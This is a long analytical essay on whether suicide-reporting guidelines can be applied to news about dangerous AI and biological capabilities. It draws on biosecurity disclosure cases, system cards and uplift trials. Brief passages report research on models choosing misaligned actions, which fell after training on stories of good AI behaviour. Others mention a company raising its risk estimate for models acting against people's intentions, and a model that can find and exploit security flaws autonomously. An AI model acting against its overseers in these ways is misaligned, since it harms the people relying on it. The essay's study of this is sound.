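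The stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations they did not cover and persisted after further training. When all the models had the same further training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had been trained on these stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had been trained on ordinary text. However, average scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

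Many of these stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, much like the coping stories behind the Papageno effect. In both cases, showing someone deal with the danger well seems to do more good than leaving it out. The parallel may be partly a coincidence, because a person in crisis who reads a hopeful interview is doing something quite different from a language model in training. The model learns to continue text the way its training text would, so if it has read thousands of stories in which an AI assistant behaves well, it will predict that an AI assistant behaves well.

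The amount of reading also differs. The team wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question in the first set, while a newspaper reader may see one story about a suicide. A model has no earlier life, distress or friends to talk to, and its developers can keep training it until they are satisfied with its answers. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were far weaker than the best ones, that they trained each version only once, and that choosing between two answers is a crude test of how a model would act on real tasks.

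The experiment gives AI developers a reason to add good examples to their training text, but it gives the writer of a single article about AI risk very little reason to stay silent. Developers can also leave an article out of the training text, so people can read a warning that models are not trained on. Suicide reporting has no equivalent option, because vulnerable readers and the general public read the same newspaper.

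### Why the suicide method cannot be repeated

Applying the before-and-after comparison from suicide research to dangerous capabilities would require counting attempts instead of deaths. A standard calculation gives how many attempts the comparison would need.

Suppose the periods before and after are equally long, and that publication multiplies the rate by R. The statistical uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio depends on the number of events in each period. If n events occur before publication and Rn afterwards, its variance is approximately 1/n + 1/(Rn), or (1 + 1/R)/n. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and for that the logarithm of R must be about 2.8 times its standard error, the square root of the variance. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, so the number needed before publication is:

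n ≈ 7.84 × (1 + 1/R) ÷ (ln R)²

| Size of the effect | Events needed before publication | Years to collect them at five events a year | Years at one event a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1.13, as for all suicides after a celebrity's suicide | 990 | 198 | 9,900 |
| R = 1.30, as for suicides by the reported method | 202 | 40 | 2,020 |
| R = 2, a doubling | 25 | 5 | 250 |

The study would then need an equally long period after publication. More than 3,500 people die by suicide in the United States in an ordinary month, so comparing the month before one death with the month after it can be enough to detect a 13% rise. The third column uses the approximate rate of American public mass shootings.

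Attempts to use biological weapons are too rare to show whether publication increases them. Since 1980 the best-known attempts by people outside governments are the food poisonings by the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon in 1984, the failed efforts of the Japanese group that later attacked the Tokyo subway, al-Qaeda's programme and the anthrax letters of 2001, or about one a decade. There were other, smaller cases, but even with ten times as many, detecting a doubling would take 25 years of data before publication and 25 years after it. Lewis and colleagues examine three disputed publications, about mousepox, bird flu and a botulinum toxin, and describe no misuse of any of them, which leaves no events from which to calculate a rate ratio.

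A very large effect could be detected with fewer events. If publication multiplied attempts by five, the formula requires about four attempts beforehand, although it becomes unreliable with numbers that small. But collecting even four would take decades, during which laboratory equipment gets cheaper, wars begin and end, and police get better at finding plots. Any of these could explain a fivefold rise over 40 years.

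There is also no clear date to divide the periods before and after publicity. A celebrity's death becomes news on one day and most of the coverage ends within weeks, but a dangerous capability usually becomes public through a series of papers, talks and news reports. Nobody can then withdraw the knowledge to see whether attempts fall again. Attempts also stay hidden. Crawford and colleagues note that the source of the Rajneeshee poisonings came to light only after one of the cult's leaders publicly asked for an investigation.

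Researchers could still measure milder outcomes, as they do in the experiments on suicidal thoughts. AI companies that block dangerous requests could compare how many they receive before and after a widely covered report, as CrowdSec did with attacks on PHP. With thousands of requests a week, they could detect even a small change. Most requests would come from curious readers, journalists and people testing the filter, so a rise would show that the report had drawn attention to the subject, but not that it had drawn anyone who meant harm.

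## How researchers, companies and journalists now describe dangerous capabilities

Nobody can count the attacks that a publication causes or prevents, so people who describe dangerous capabilities rely on precedent, argument and judgement. In biology, much of the precedent comes from a dispute over publishing bird flu research.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called the result "very bad news" and described the virus as one of the most dangerous anyone could make. Alarmed headlines followed, and *Engaging the normative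 question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites a *New York Times* editorial that warned of "an engineered doomsday".

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had sent a similar one to *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research others could misuse, to review both. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse.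 A month later 39 flu researchers agreed to pause this type of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish one of the revised papers in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. The revised papers included more information about how the viruses spread, and the board now thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. One member, Ken Berns, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that there was no good international system for sending the missing details to the people who needed them and no agency was willing to run one.

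The scientists who wanted full publication argued that health officials who know which mutations to look for can watch for them in wild birds. Opponents worried that the same details would make a dangerous strain much easier to create. But by the time the board first voted, the public had already learned from the conference and the headlines that such a virus was possible. Leaving out the methods could have limited the technical information available to an attacker but could not have undone the publicity.

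The US government responded by requiring its agencies, from March 2012, to review certain dangerous experiments before funding them. Epstein notes that the 2024 version of the policy still covered only government-funded research, so a private laboratory could do the same work without review.

### Asking whom the information would help

Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to predict hazards before starting work, estimate how much the information would help defenders and attackers, and release it in the way that most disadvantages attackers. They reject the common framing of disputes over disclosure as a choice between openness and secrecy, because both can backfire and because a fact that is harmless in one person's hands can be dangerous in another's.

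Some researchers offer tests for judging how dangerous a piece of information is. They would treat it as high risk only if it adds a lot to what is already public. If an attacker needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to publish. Information is also more dangerous if it can replace something attackers lack, such as money or skill, and it can become more dangerous as techniques get cheaper. When the risk is uncertain, they recommend caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

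Their best example of secrecy backfiring began in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. Because no treatment existed, they were allowed to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence. That limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original report, including its claim about antitoxins. Withholding the sequence may have kept someone from making a weapon, but it also delayed the correction.

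Lewis and colleagues favour options between full release and silence, such as checking who is asking for sensitive material or publishing a finding without pointing out how someone could misuse it. Researchers could also write in technical language that only specialists understand, though Lewis and colleagues admit that this protection may not last. It is already weaker now that anyone can use an AI model to get an explanation of a scientific paper.

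### The RAND framework

Under these principles, a laboratory must still work out who should decide, and when. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, designed for RAND's own biosecurity projects.

Before a project is approved, the lead researcher fills in a short form describing any dangerous information the work might produce, who could misuse it and what good it could do. The form takes less than half an hour, and a researcher who expects no such information can stop after one question. The researcher fills in a longer form within eight weeks of the start, or by the midpoint of a short project, and completes both forms again at the end, before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

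The longer form includes scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. The two average scores place the project in one of four groups.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish it without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
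| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls in the intermediate group. Atanda and colleagues warn that the scores are crude for unlikely disasters, because the lowest likelihood score covers both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. For an event that would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at 0.01% and 10,000 at 1%. They advise calculating the expected deaths directly in such cases.

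The organisation's leaders make the final decision. They can choose to call in a review board of internal and outside experts, but the board only advises. This is a weakness, since the organisation usually benefits from publishing its work. The high-risk option also depends on recipients keeping the information secret. One expert consulted for the project said it is very hard to control information after giving it to a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

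Atanda and colleagues tried the questions on RAND projects and in a tabletop exercise, but these trials cannot show whether the procedure prevents misuse. The procedure's main advantage is that it makes people think about publication before they have results they are eager to publish. The listed actions cover what to release and to whom, but not how vividly to describe it.

### Fixing the problem before publishing

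In late 2023 a team led by Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, found that AI tools could redesign a known toxin to evade the software that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous requests. A White House biosecurity official saw the paper at a workshop and told the team that it probably should not distribute the paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

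Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how a team worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations to improve screening. The team borrowed this approach from computer security, where researchers keep a new flaw secret until a fix is available. It published nothing until companies had widely adopted the fixes.

The first version described the work vaguely, partly so that no one could reproduce it, and *Science* rejected it for that reason. The team then put the sensitive data and code in the care of a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Researchers who want the material must give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of experts reviews each request. More dangerous material is in a higher tier, and approved users sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Microsoft gave the non-profit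 an endowment to keep the system running. *Science* accepted this arrangement and published the paper in October 2025.

This arrangement supplied a working channel for the details and an organisation willing to run it, both of which the bird flu board had lacked in 2012. It depends on the committee's ability to tell legitimate scientists from impostors. It also suits problems that have a fix, but defenders cannot update the human immune system as they can software. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the American security non-profit NTI, applies a similar idea to the tools themselves, with stricter access controls for riskier ones.

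The controls on the data did not cover how people described the work. One of the researchers told The Tech, a student newspaper, that his heart froze when he saw the redesigned toxins pass "like a hot knife through butter". Readers are more likely to remember that comparison than the article's caveat that nobody made any of the redesigned toxins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

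### The public warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a warning about mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms made entirely from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They concluded that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread widely, and estimated that the ability to make them was at least a decade away. Most of the group had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

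The group's accompanying *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* acknowledges that publishing it would draw attention to a potentially destructive development, but gives two reasons for doing so. One is that well-meaning scientists were already working towards mirror life and would probably have made it if nobody had objected. The other is that making it would take many skilled people, a large budget and years of effort, so a malicious group could not do it alone. A public warning would therefore discourage the scientists and funders whose help malicious people would need, while giving those people very little useful information.

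This reasoning applies the tests that Lewis and colleagues proposed well, because very few people could misuse the idea soon and the people who could stop it are scientists who read *Science*. It is less reassuring over several decades, because the warning will stay public while the technology gets easier. The decision to publish therefore depends on keeping the barriers high. Adamala and colleagues recommend that funders not support attempts to create mirror bacteria and that scientists avoid making certain key components. They do not recommend new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine.

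Some scientists think the alarm came too early. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the molecular biologist Ting Zhu says mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science, and Zhu and others argue against a broad moratorium on early research. Both sides agree that nobody can make mirror bacteria now, so they disagree mostly about how early to restrict the work.

### What AI companies publish

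AI companies usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. These documents are now a main source for journalists who write about dangerous capabilities.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that its judgement about biological risk was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also called Mythos 5 its most capable model at hacking tasks. Fable 5 has filters that detect such tasks and pass them to an older model, so its results are similar to the older model's. In the September card for the next versions, Anthropic names some of the hacking tests and says that Mythos 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5 on almost all of those it reports.

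Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the level at which its own rules require stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, it said, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI (2026) updated some test results in the full system card weeks after the launch, as the card's change log shows, so reporters who quote a card should check its date.

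Both companies announce a capability openly and then restrict who can use it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, and a wider programme for defenders would follow. These restrictions limit access to the tool but don't stop news of it from spreading, and the disclosure was much faster than Microsoft's. The company has good reason to disclose quickly, because defenders everywhere need to prepare for a model that can find flaws in any software, and there is no single fix to wait for.

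Outsiders can judge these claims only if the cards describe the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) takes this view and examines what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included or left out of three reports from spring 2025. Some omissions protect the public, such as leaving out the questions in a biological weapons test and the model's correct answers, but others protect only the company. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" in a biological trial for its 2024 model Claude 3 without giving the number of participants, their expertise or whether the result was statistically significant. Those details would not help an attacker, and without them nobody can tell how much the result means.

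### Rules for talking about biological threats

*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) advises people on an introductory biosecurity course not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm and to use well-known historical examples. It also recommends focusing on defences that work against many threats at once, and consulting others before publishing, because one person can release a dangerous idea that 24 others thought of and kept to themselves.

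Their list of topics that seem safe to discuss shows where they draw the line. People can talk about how well AI models provide information on long-known biological weapons, but discussing a model's ability to suggest new ones may be hazardous. People can say that some DNA suppliers screen their orders badly, but should not list the suppliers. In both cases, describing the general problem is fine, but giving specifics that an attacker could use is dangerous. They also suggest that someone worried about where a conversation is heading may want to change the subject without saying why, since an objection can itself draw attention to the idea.

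Bakerlee and Alexanian defend their caution with a hypothetical weapon design. It accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and people would discover it anyway in 10 years. Publishing it now would mean 30 years of exposure instead of 20, so the risk from that design would rise by half. They say this adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but it raises the total by 2.5%, which is much less. If the chance of a catastrophe over the 30 years were 2%, publication would raise it to 2.05%. That could still mean many expected deaths, and the calculation leaves out anything defenders might do with ten extra years.

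These rules are for students, and a newsroom would need others for headlines, pictures and prominence. In *Anonymous answers*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours published the views of 11 biosecurity experts, including some advice on tone. One expert wants people to talk about threats in a measured way that points towards solutions. Another thinks exciting stories about someone building a terrible weapon in a garage are more likely to inspire an attacker than technical papers are. This expert would rather people explained that such a project would be slow and expensive and would probably end in arrest. This is similar to the advice to avoid romanticising suicide, though nobody has tested whether describing weapons projects this way deters anyone.

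### The case against secrecy

Several experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours think their field keeps too many secrets. When one of them started work in biosecurity, colleagues would not describe the problem, which made it hard to define. This expert says secrecy leads people to misjudge risks, reduces the number of people working on them and makes outsiders doubt that the danger is real. Another complains that companies that make DNA have to judge suspicious orders without knowing everything the government knows about which sequences are dangerous.

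The most serious criticism of secrecy is that it protects bad reasoning. One expert says that a few people have gained a lot of power in biosecurity by citing information hazards, and that in areas where the expert can check their work, they make too many mistakes to deserve that much trust. Newcomers have even less information, so they have little choice but to defer.

Secrecy also makes policy proposals hard to evaluate. Suppose an adviser asks governments to buy a $500 respirator for 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, at a total cost of about $40 billion. A finance minister will want to know what kind of outbreak would justify the purchase and why cheaper masks would not do. If the adviser replies that the answer is too dangerous to share, the minister can only trust the adviser or refuse.

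Bakerlee and Alexanian, who favour caution, argue that many of the best defences work against a wide range of threats, so an adviser can make the case for them using past pandemics. They also think it is fairly safe to discuss an imaginary virus with a stated death rate and level of contagiousness, as long as nobody speculates about the biology that would produce those traits. A minister could check most of the argument for respirators on that basis. Bakerlee and Alexanian add that biological weaknesses are often much harder to fix than software flaws, so revealing one may help attackers for longer.

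One of the 11 experts would go further and withhold even general warnings from the public unless they are necessary. This expert points out that in the early 1940s the possibility of an atomic bomb was guarded as closely as its design. But secrecy can also reveal that there is something to hide, as it did in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become military, and wrote to Stalin.

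The critics are right that secrecy has drawbacks, as the botulinum case clearly shows, but they are less convincing when they treat secrecy as a single policy. A written channel for sensitive details, such as the one Microsoft paid for, lets more people check a claim without making the details public. Another of the experts notes that academics have few such channels. This may explain why so many decisions end in either silence or full publication.

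### Whether the alarm runs ahead of the evidence

Other critics think people talk about these dangers too much. Peppin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a flurry of news reports about AI and biological weapons, often featuring the heads of companies and think tanks, had shaped policy without good evidence. They examined four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. An early one, which reported alarming results, used about ten students and did not test what they could have found on the internet without AI. A RAND study of 45 people and an OpenAI study of 100 made that comparison and found no statistically significant benefit from AI.

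The fourth was Anthropic's trial of Claude 3. Peppin and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, because Anthropic did not report whether its result was significant. Small trials can also miss real effects. Some of the critics worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that would have to follow any new rules, but this does not make their criticism of the early study less sound.

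Their main point about the evidence was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. They warned that the studies did not rule out risks from more capable models, and Anthropic's 2026 judgements concern models several generations newer. They also argued that an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as a plan. That argument still applies, so a report that a model "could help build a bioweapon" should explain which step the model helps with and whom it helps.

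A more cynical complaint is that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products, because a model that can break into well-protected systems also sounds like one worth buying. Companies do have that incentive, but a dangerous rating also brings restrictions. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and had to strengthen its protections. Companies also publish conclusions that make poor advertisements. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking tests. The best defence against exaggeration is to publish enough detail about the tests for outsiders to check the claims, which is also what the critics of secrecy want.

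The complaint that such warnings are advertising is harder to apply to someone who leaves the company. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported in its newsletter that month that public attention to AI risk had surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

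Coxon's warning needed publicity to work, because it was about how companies behave, and voters and legislators can act on that only if they hear about it. It described no method or weak point, so it gave a would-be attacker almost nothing to use. The surge shows that the warning reached people, but not that it made anyone safer. An accurate news report would have needed both halves of Hubinger's answer, because the 10% figure alone suggests that the danger comes from the models people use today.

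## Applying the reporting rules to dangerous capabilities, one by one

Nobody appears to have published a version of the suicide guidelines for reports on dangerous capabilities. Bostrom comes closest. He lists the Werther effect among information hazards and describes an "evocation hazard", the risk that a vivid account will set off something in a reader's mind that a dry account of the same facts would not. SAVE has adapted the suicide rules to mass shootings, but those rules still deal with people and what they did. Extending them to a technology is a matter of argument. Each rule should be judged by whether its original purpose still applies and by what readers would lose if reporters followed it.

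| Advice on reporting suicide | Closest equivalent for a dangerous capability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do not describe the method | Leave out working details and specific weak points | Carries over |
| Do not call a method new, easy or spreading | Say when and how a test showed the capability, but do not call misuse easy | Needs changing |
| Keep stories out of prominent positions and do not repeat them | Keep warnings off the front page | Fails |
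| Avoid sensational headlines | Put the finding and its limits in the headline | Carries over |
| Do not reduce a death to one cause | Do not present AI as the only thing an attacker lacks | Carries over |
| Do not glorify the person | Do not make attackers, or the capability, look admirable | Carries over |
| Take particular care with celebrities | Ask what evidence and interests lie behind a famous person's warning | Needs changing |
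| Say where to find help | Say what protects people and who has to act | Needs changing |
| Tell stories of coping | Report defences that worked and people who turned back | Needs changing |

### Details, newness and prominence

WHO calls the suicide method its greatest area of concern. If editors decide to mention it, WHO asks them to do so once, in the middle of the story and in general terms. Details of a dangerous capability, like reports of new suicide methods, can give readers knowledge they did not have, so there is a stronger reason to leave them out than there is for well-known methods.

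Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, from idea hazards, in which a general idea is enough to help someone who can work out the rest. Journalists rarely have the data. They can safely say that a model gives some help with long-known biological weapons if they leave out the agent, the stage at which the model helped most and any wording that got past its safeguards.

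The rule matters more for scientists than for reporters. Atanda and colleagues write that al-Qaeda's biological programme copied methods from articles in leading scientific journals. A newspaper would have added little to those articles. Omitting methods from a scientific paper does real harm, as the botulinum case showed, so the details need to be shared through a controlled channel. A news story loses almost nothing by omitting them, since hardly any readers could check a laboratory procedure.

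The advice against calling a method new has a serious basis. Samaritans reports that after wide coverage of one death in part of East Asia, a previously unknown method grew from none to a quarter of all suicides there within three years. But a capability report can't follow this rule literally, because often the news is that something has become possible, and health officials need to know when that happened. They may also need to know how many people have access, so it can be useful to say that a capability is "spreading" if the report gives a number.

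Discussions of dangerous capabilities should avoid calling misuse "easy". Samaritans tells journalists never to describe a death as quick or easy. In its 1999 memo, al-Qaeda also singled out the claims of ease in Western warnings. Calling misuse easy is usually inaccurate as well, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practice.

WHO advises news outlets to put suicide stories on inside pages or in the second or third segment of television news, and never in a live blog. This makes sense when harm grows with the audience, because a larger audience contains more vulnerable people. But someone looking for a weapon will read the inside pages or the specialist press, while a legislator may read only the front page. Giving a well-founded warning about a dangerous capability less prominence would therefore hide it from the people who could respond and do little to hide it from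 an attacker.

Part of the advice on repetition is worth keeping. WHO warns against flooding a community with suicide coverage, even when it is well meant. A newspaper could run ten front-page stories about regulating AI without describing how an attack might unfold. Retelling the same attack scenario in each story would keep it in front of readers and add nothing to the debate.

### Headlines, causes and people

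Accuracy is reason enough to avoid sensational headlines about capabilities. Bostrom's evocation hazard, the risk that the way information is presented triggers harmful thoughts, is another reason, but nobody has tested whether such headlines encourage attackers. WHO goes further and asks editors to keep the word "suicide" out of most headlines. An equivalent rule for "bioweapon" would often leave readers unable to tell what a story was about.

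The headline of Jackson's (2025) article for the technology site eWeek, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, is fairly careful because it names the source and includes "may". The article's opening is more careful still, adding that the abilities that could help medicine could also help an attacker. WHO advises reporters to work with whoever writes the headline. Pictures matter too. Reidenberg and colleagues advise against images of suicide methods, and a picture of a hooded figure with a test tube likewise makes the danger look exciting. Jackson's article used a plain photograph of culture dishes, which is adequate.

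A suicide report that blames one cause may lead readers with the same problem to identify with the person who died. Readers don't identify with a chatbot, but single-cause stories about AI do harm in other ways. The claim that "AI lets anyone build a virus" encourages would-be attackers by suggesting that only one thing was missing, and it distracts legislators from other barriers, such as checks on DNA orders. One sentence that mentions materials, equipment and skill is enough to correct this impression. It should not rank them, because a ranked list of obstacles would show an attacker where to start.

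Most capability reports have no attacker to glorify. When there is one, such as a biohacker or a past terrorist, the rules for reporting on suicide and mass shootings apply almost unchanged. Reports can also glamorize the capability itself, which is easier to overlook. Bakerlee and Alexanian think it plausible that the scientists who raised the alarm about nuclear weapons in the 1940s sped up the arms race. Governments may imitate one another, and an article that presents a model's hacking ability as a national triumph encourages rivals to want the same. They would probably want it anyway, but writers can drop the triumphal tone without losing anything useful to readers.

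WHO compares reports of a celebrity's suicide to a celebrity endorsement. A famous scientist who warns about a weapon is not endorsing it, so the rule's original purpose doesn't apply. But fame still lets a claim spread without much evidence, so reporters should ask prominent people what they or their company tested and what they stand to gain or lose. If editors gave famous people less space, they would also cut out some of the few people with inside knowledge.

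### Help and coping

People in a suicidal crisis are often undecided, and a helpline gives them somewhere to turn. People planning mass harm seldom look for help, so a phone number can't serve the same purpose. Other readers do need to know what to do. During the PHP emergency of October 2026, website owners needed to know which measure would protect them, and the rumours mostly left it out. Friends of a potential attacker may need to know whom to tell, since most mass shooters researchers have studied had told somebody about violent thoughts.

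An ordinary reader can do little about biological risks, and a reporter should not invent something for them to do. It is more honest to describe what governments, laboratories and companies could do. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) does this well, presenting AI-enabled weapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and building the story around nine protective measures from RAND. WHO recommends listing only a few sources of help, because a long list leaves readers unsure which to use. By the same reasoning, nine measures are probably too many for a short article.

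The trials of coping stories give no reason to think that a hopeful article would dissuade a malicious reader. Such stories may have more influence on what Crawford and colleagues call careless actors, who take risks without wanting to hurt anyone. The scientists who had hoped to create mirror bacteria and then argued against it are a useful example for them. An account of a solved problem may also show legislators that funding can help.

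Companies will gladly supply stories like these, so they call for caution. WHO asks journalists not to present survivors as heroic or miraculous, because people in crisis may feel they could never do the same. The equivalent mistake with a technical defence is to make it look complete. A report on a new filter or screening tool should describe what still gets through, at least in general terms.

### A few dangerous readers instead of many vulnerable ones

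The WHO estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, and many more think about it. Because so many readers are vulnerable, a reporting rule that slightly lowers the risk for each of them can save lives. But very few people want to cause mass harm, and even fewer could do it, so almost no one who reads a capability report could become an attacker because of it.

Suicide reports mostly affect intention, since a person in crisis usually has some means available. Reports on dangerous capabilities can affect both intention and ability, which is why Crawford and colleagues separate ideas from implementation details. Details may help a terrorist who lacks skill, but a skilled scientist doesn't need them and would be dangerous only with a motive. The FBI believed such a scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters. For someone like that, the rules on glamour and notoriety matter more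 than the rule on technical detail.

Even a small average effect is a concern, because one successful attack could be catastrophic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five readers want to attack and have some of the means, and that an article raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The article then adds 0.0005 expected attacks. If an attack would kill a million people, that is 500 expected deaths from a change that no study could detect.

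The same arithmetic applies to defence. Suppose the article also persuades a government to spend more on protection, which cuts the chance of such an attack over the next decade from 1% to 0.9%. That prevents 0.001 expected attacks and saves 1,000 expected lives, twice the number lost. If the death toll were ten million, both figures would be ten times as large, and publication would still save twice as many lives as were lost. The scale of a possible catastrophe therefore doesn't justify silence by itself, but it makes it more important to judge whether a particular sentence helps attackers more than defenders.

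Another reason to withhold technical details is that an editor can publish them later but cannot take them back once they are printed. Unlike a general warning, a technical detail usually doesn't lose much of its value if it comes late.

### What voters need and what companies gain

A reader can understand a death without learning the method, so reporters can leave out the method and remove much of the danger without losing the story. A capability report can leave out less, because voters and defenders often need to know the same fact that might interest an attacker, that a model can now help with a dangerous task.

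Crawford and colleagues give a 1972 example of how openness can make research safer. A graduate student mentioned her laboratory's plans to other students, and another scientist then raised dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through. They also describe an invented case in which the public never hears of a risk and politicians see no reason to pay for protection against it.

Of the differences between reporting on suicide and reporting on AI capabilities, the suicide rules deal least well with commercial interest. An AI company may gain from a report that its model is powerful, and at other times from a report that its model is safe, whereas no company makes money when a newspaper describes a suicide method as effective. Reporters on capabilities therefore need a rule that WHO does not have, which is to state who ran the test, who paid for it and what the researchers compared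 the model with.

This matters even when the source has no product to sell. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that worked with OpenAI, announced findings that "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The announcement appears to describe the 2025 pilot trial, which was too small to give a statistically significant result either way. A journalist who relied on the announcement would have reported an effect that the trial had not established.

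Reassuring claims need dates too. The post *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that by April 2025, four months after the review by Peppin and colleagues found no immediate risk, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its own "high" level of risk. Anyone who quoted the review that summer without its date would have misled readers.

### Whether to borrow the template at all

A supporter of the template could say that most of it is a precaution that takes little effort. Leaving out working details, toning down headlines and mentioning more than one barrier would make most articles more accurate even if no attacker ever read them. Attempts are so rare that waiting for proof would take centuries. The suicide guidelines also give editors a practical middle course between printing everything and avoiding the subject, and some newsrooms have managed to follow it on deadline.

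This is a good argument for the rules that require little sacrifice, but it does not cover the rule on prominence, which requires more. People who accept the argument may also be tempted to claim the authority of the suicide research along with its advice. That research counted deaths. SAVE's rules for mass shootings are untested, and rules for capabilities would be even further removed from that evidence. Anyone who proposes them should defend them as good journalism and avoid claiming that they prevent attacks.

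One objection to these rules is that they turn into taboos. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Contagion Theory and a Reporting Taboo* describes a team of Canadian journalists who believed strongly that a story was in the public interest but faced a long-standing reluctance to cover suicide. Fear of contagion has led many news outlets to minimise their reports on the subject. Biosecurity already has a culture of secrecy, and if editors came to believe that responsible people avoid discussing it, that would help any company or official with something to hide.

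Suppression can also draw attention, as the attempt to ban *Spycatcher* did. Crawford and colleagues describe another way to backfire, called idea inoculation. If the first people to promote a good idea do it badly, others may dismiss better versions later. A heavy-handed code for journalists could lead people to dismiss the idea of careful reporting altogether.

Good drafting would answer part of this. A guideline could open by saying that the public needs coverage of dangerous capabilities, and list what to include before what to leave out. It could state that safety never justifies hiding the number of participants, the comparison group, the source of funds or the weakness of a safeguard that a company has advertised. Hurried editors might still remember only the prohibitions. Similarly, WHO has noticed that readers of articles contrasting myths with facts tend to recall the myths.

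On balance, it is better to borrow the advice on wording, drop the advice on prominence, and avoid the word "contagion", which implies a process that nobody has shown to occur with capabilities.

### One trial reported three ways

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

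The participants attempted five tasks without instruction, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of the tasks simulated the process of making a virus, and the team used a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The data are consistent with any effect from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

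The trial was less informative than planned because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though it counts against a very large effect.

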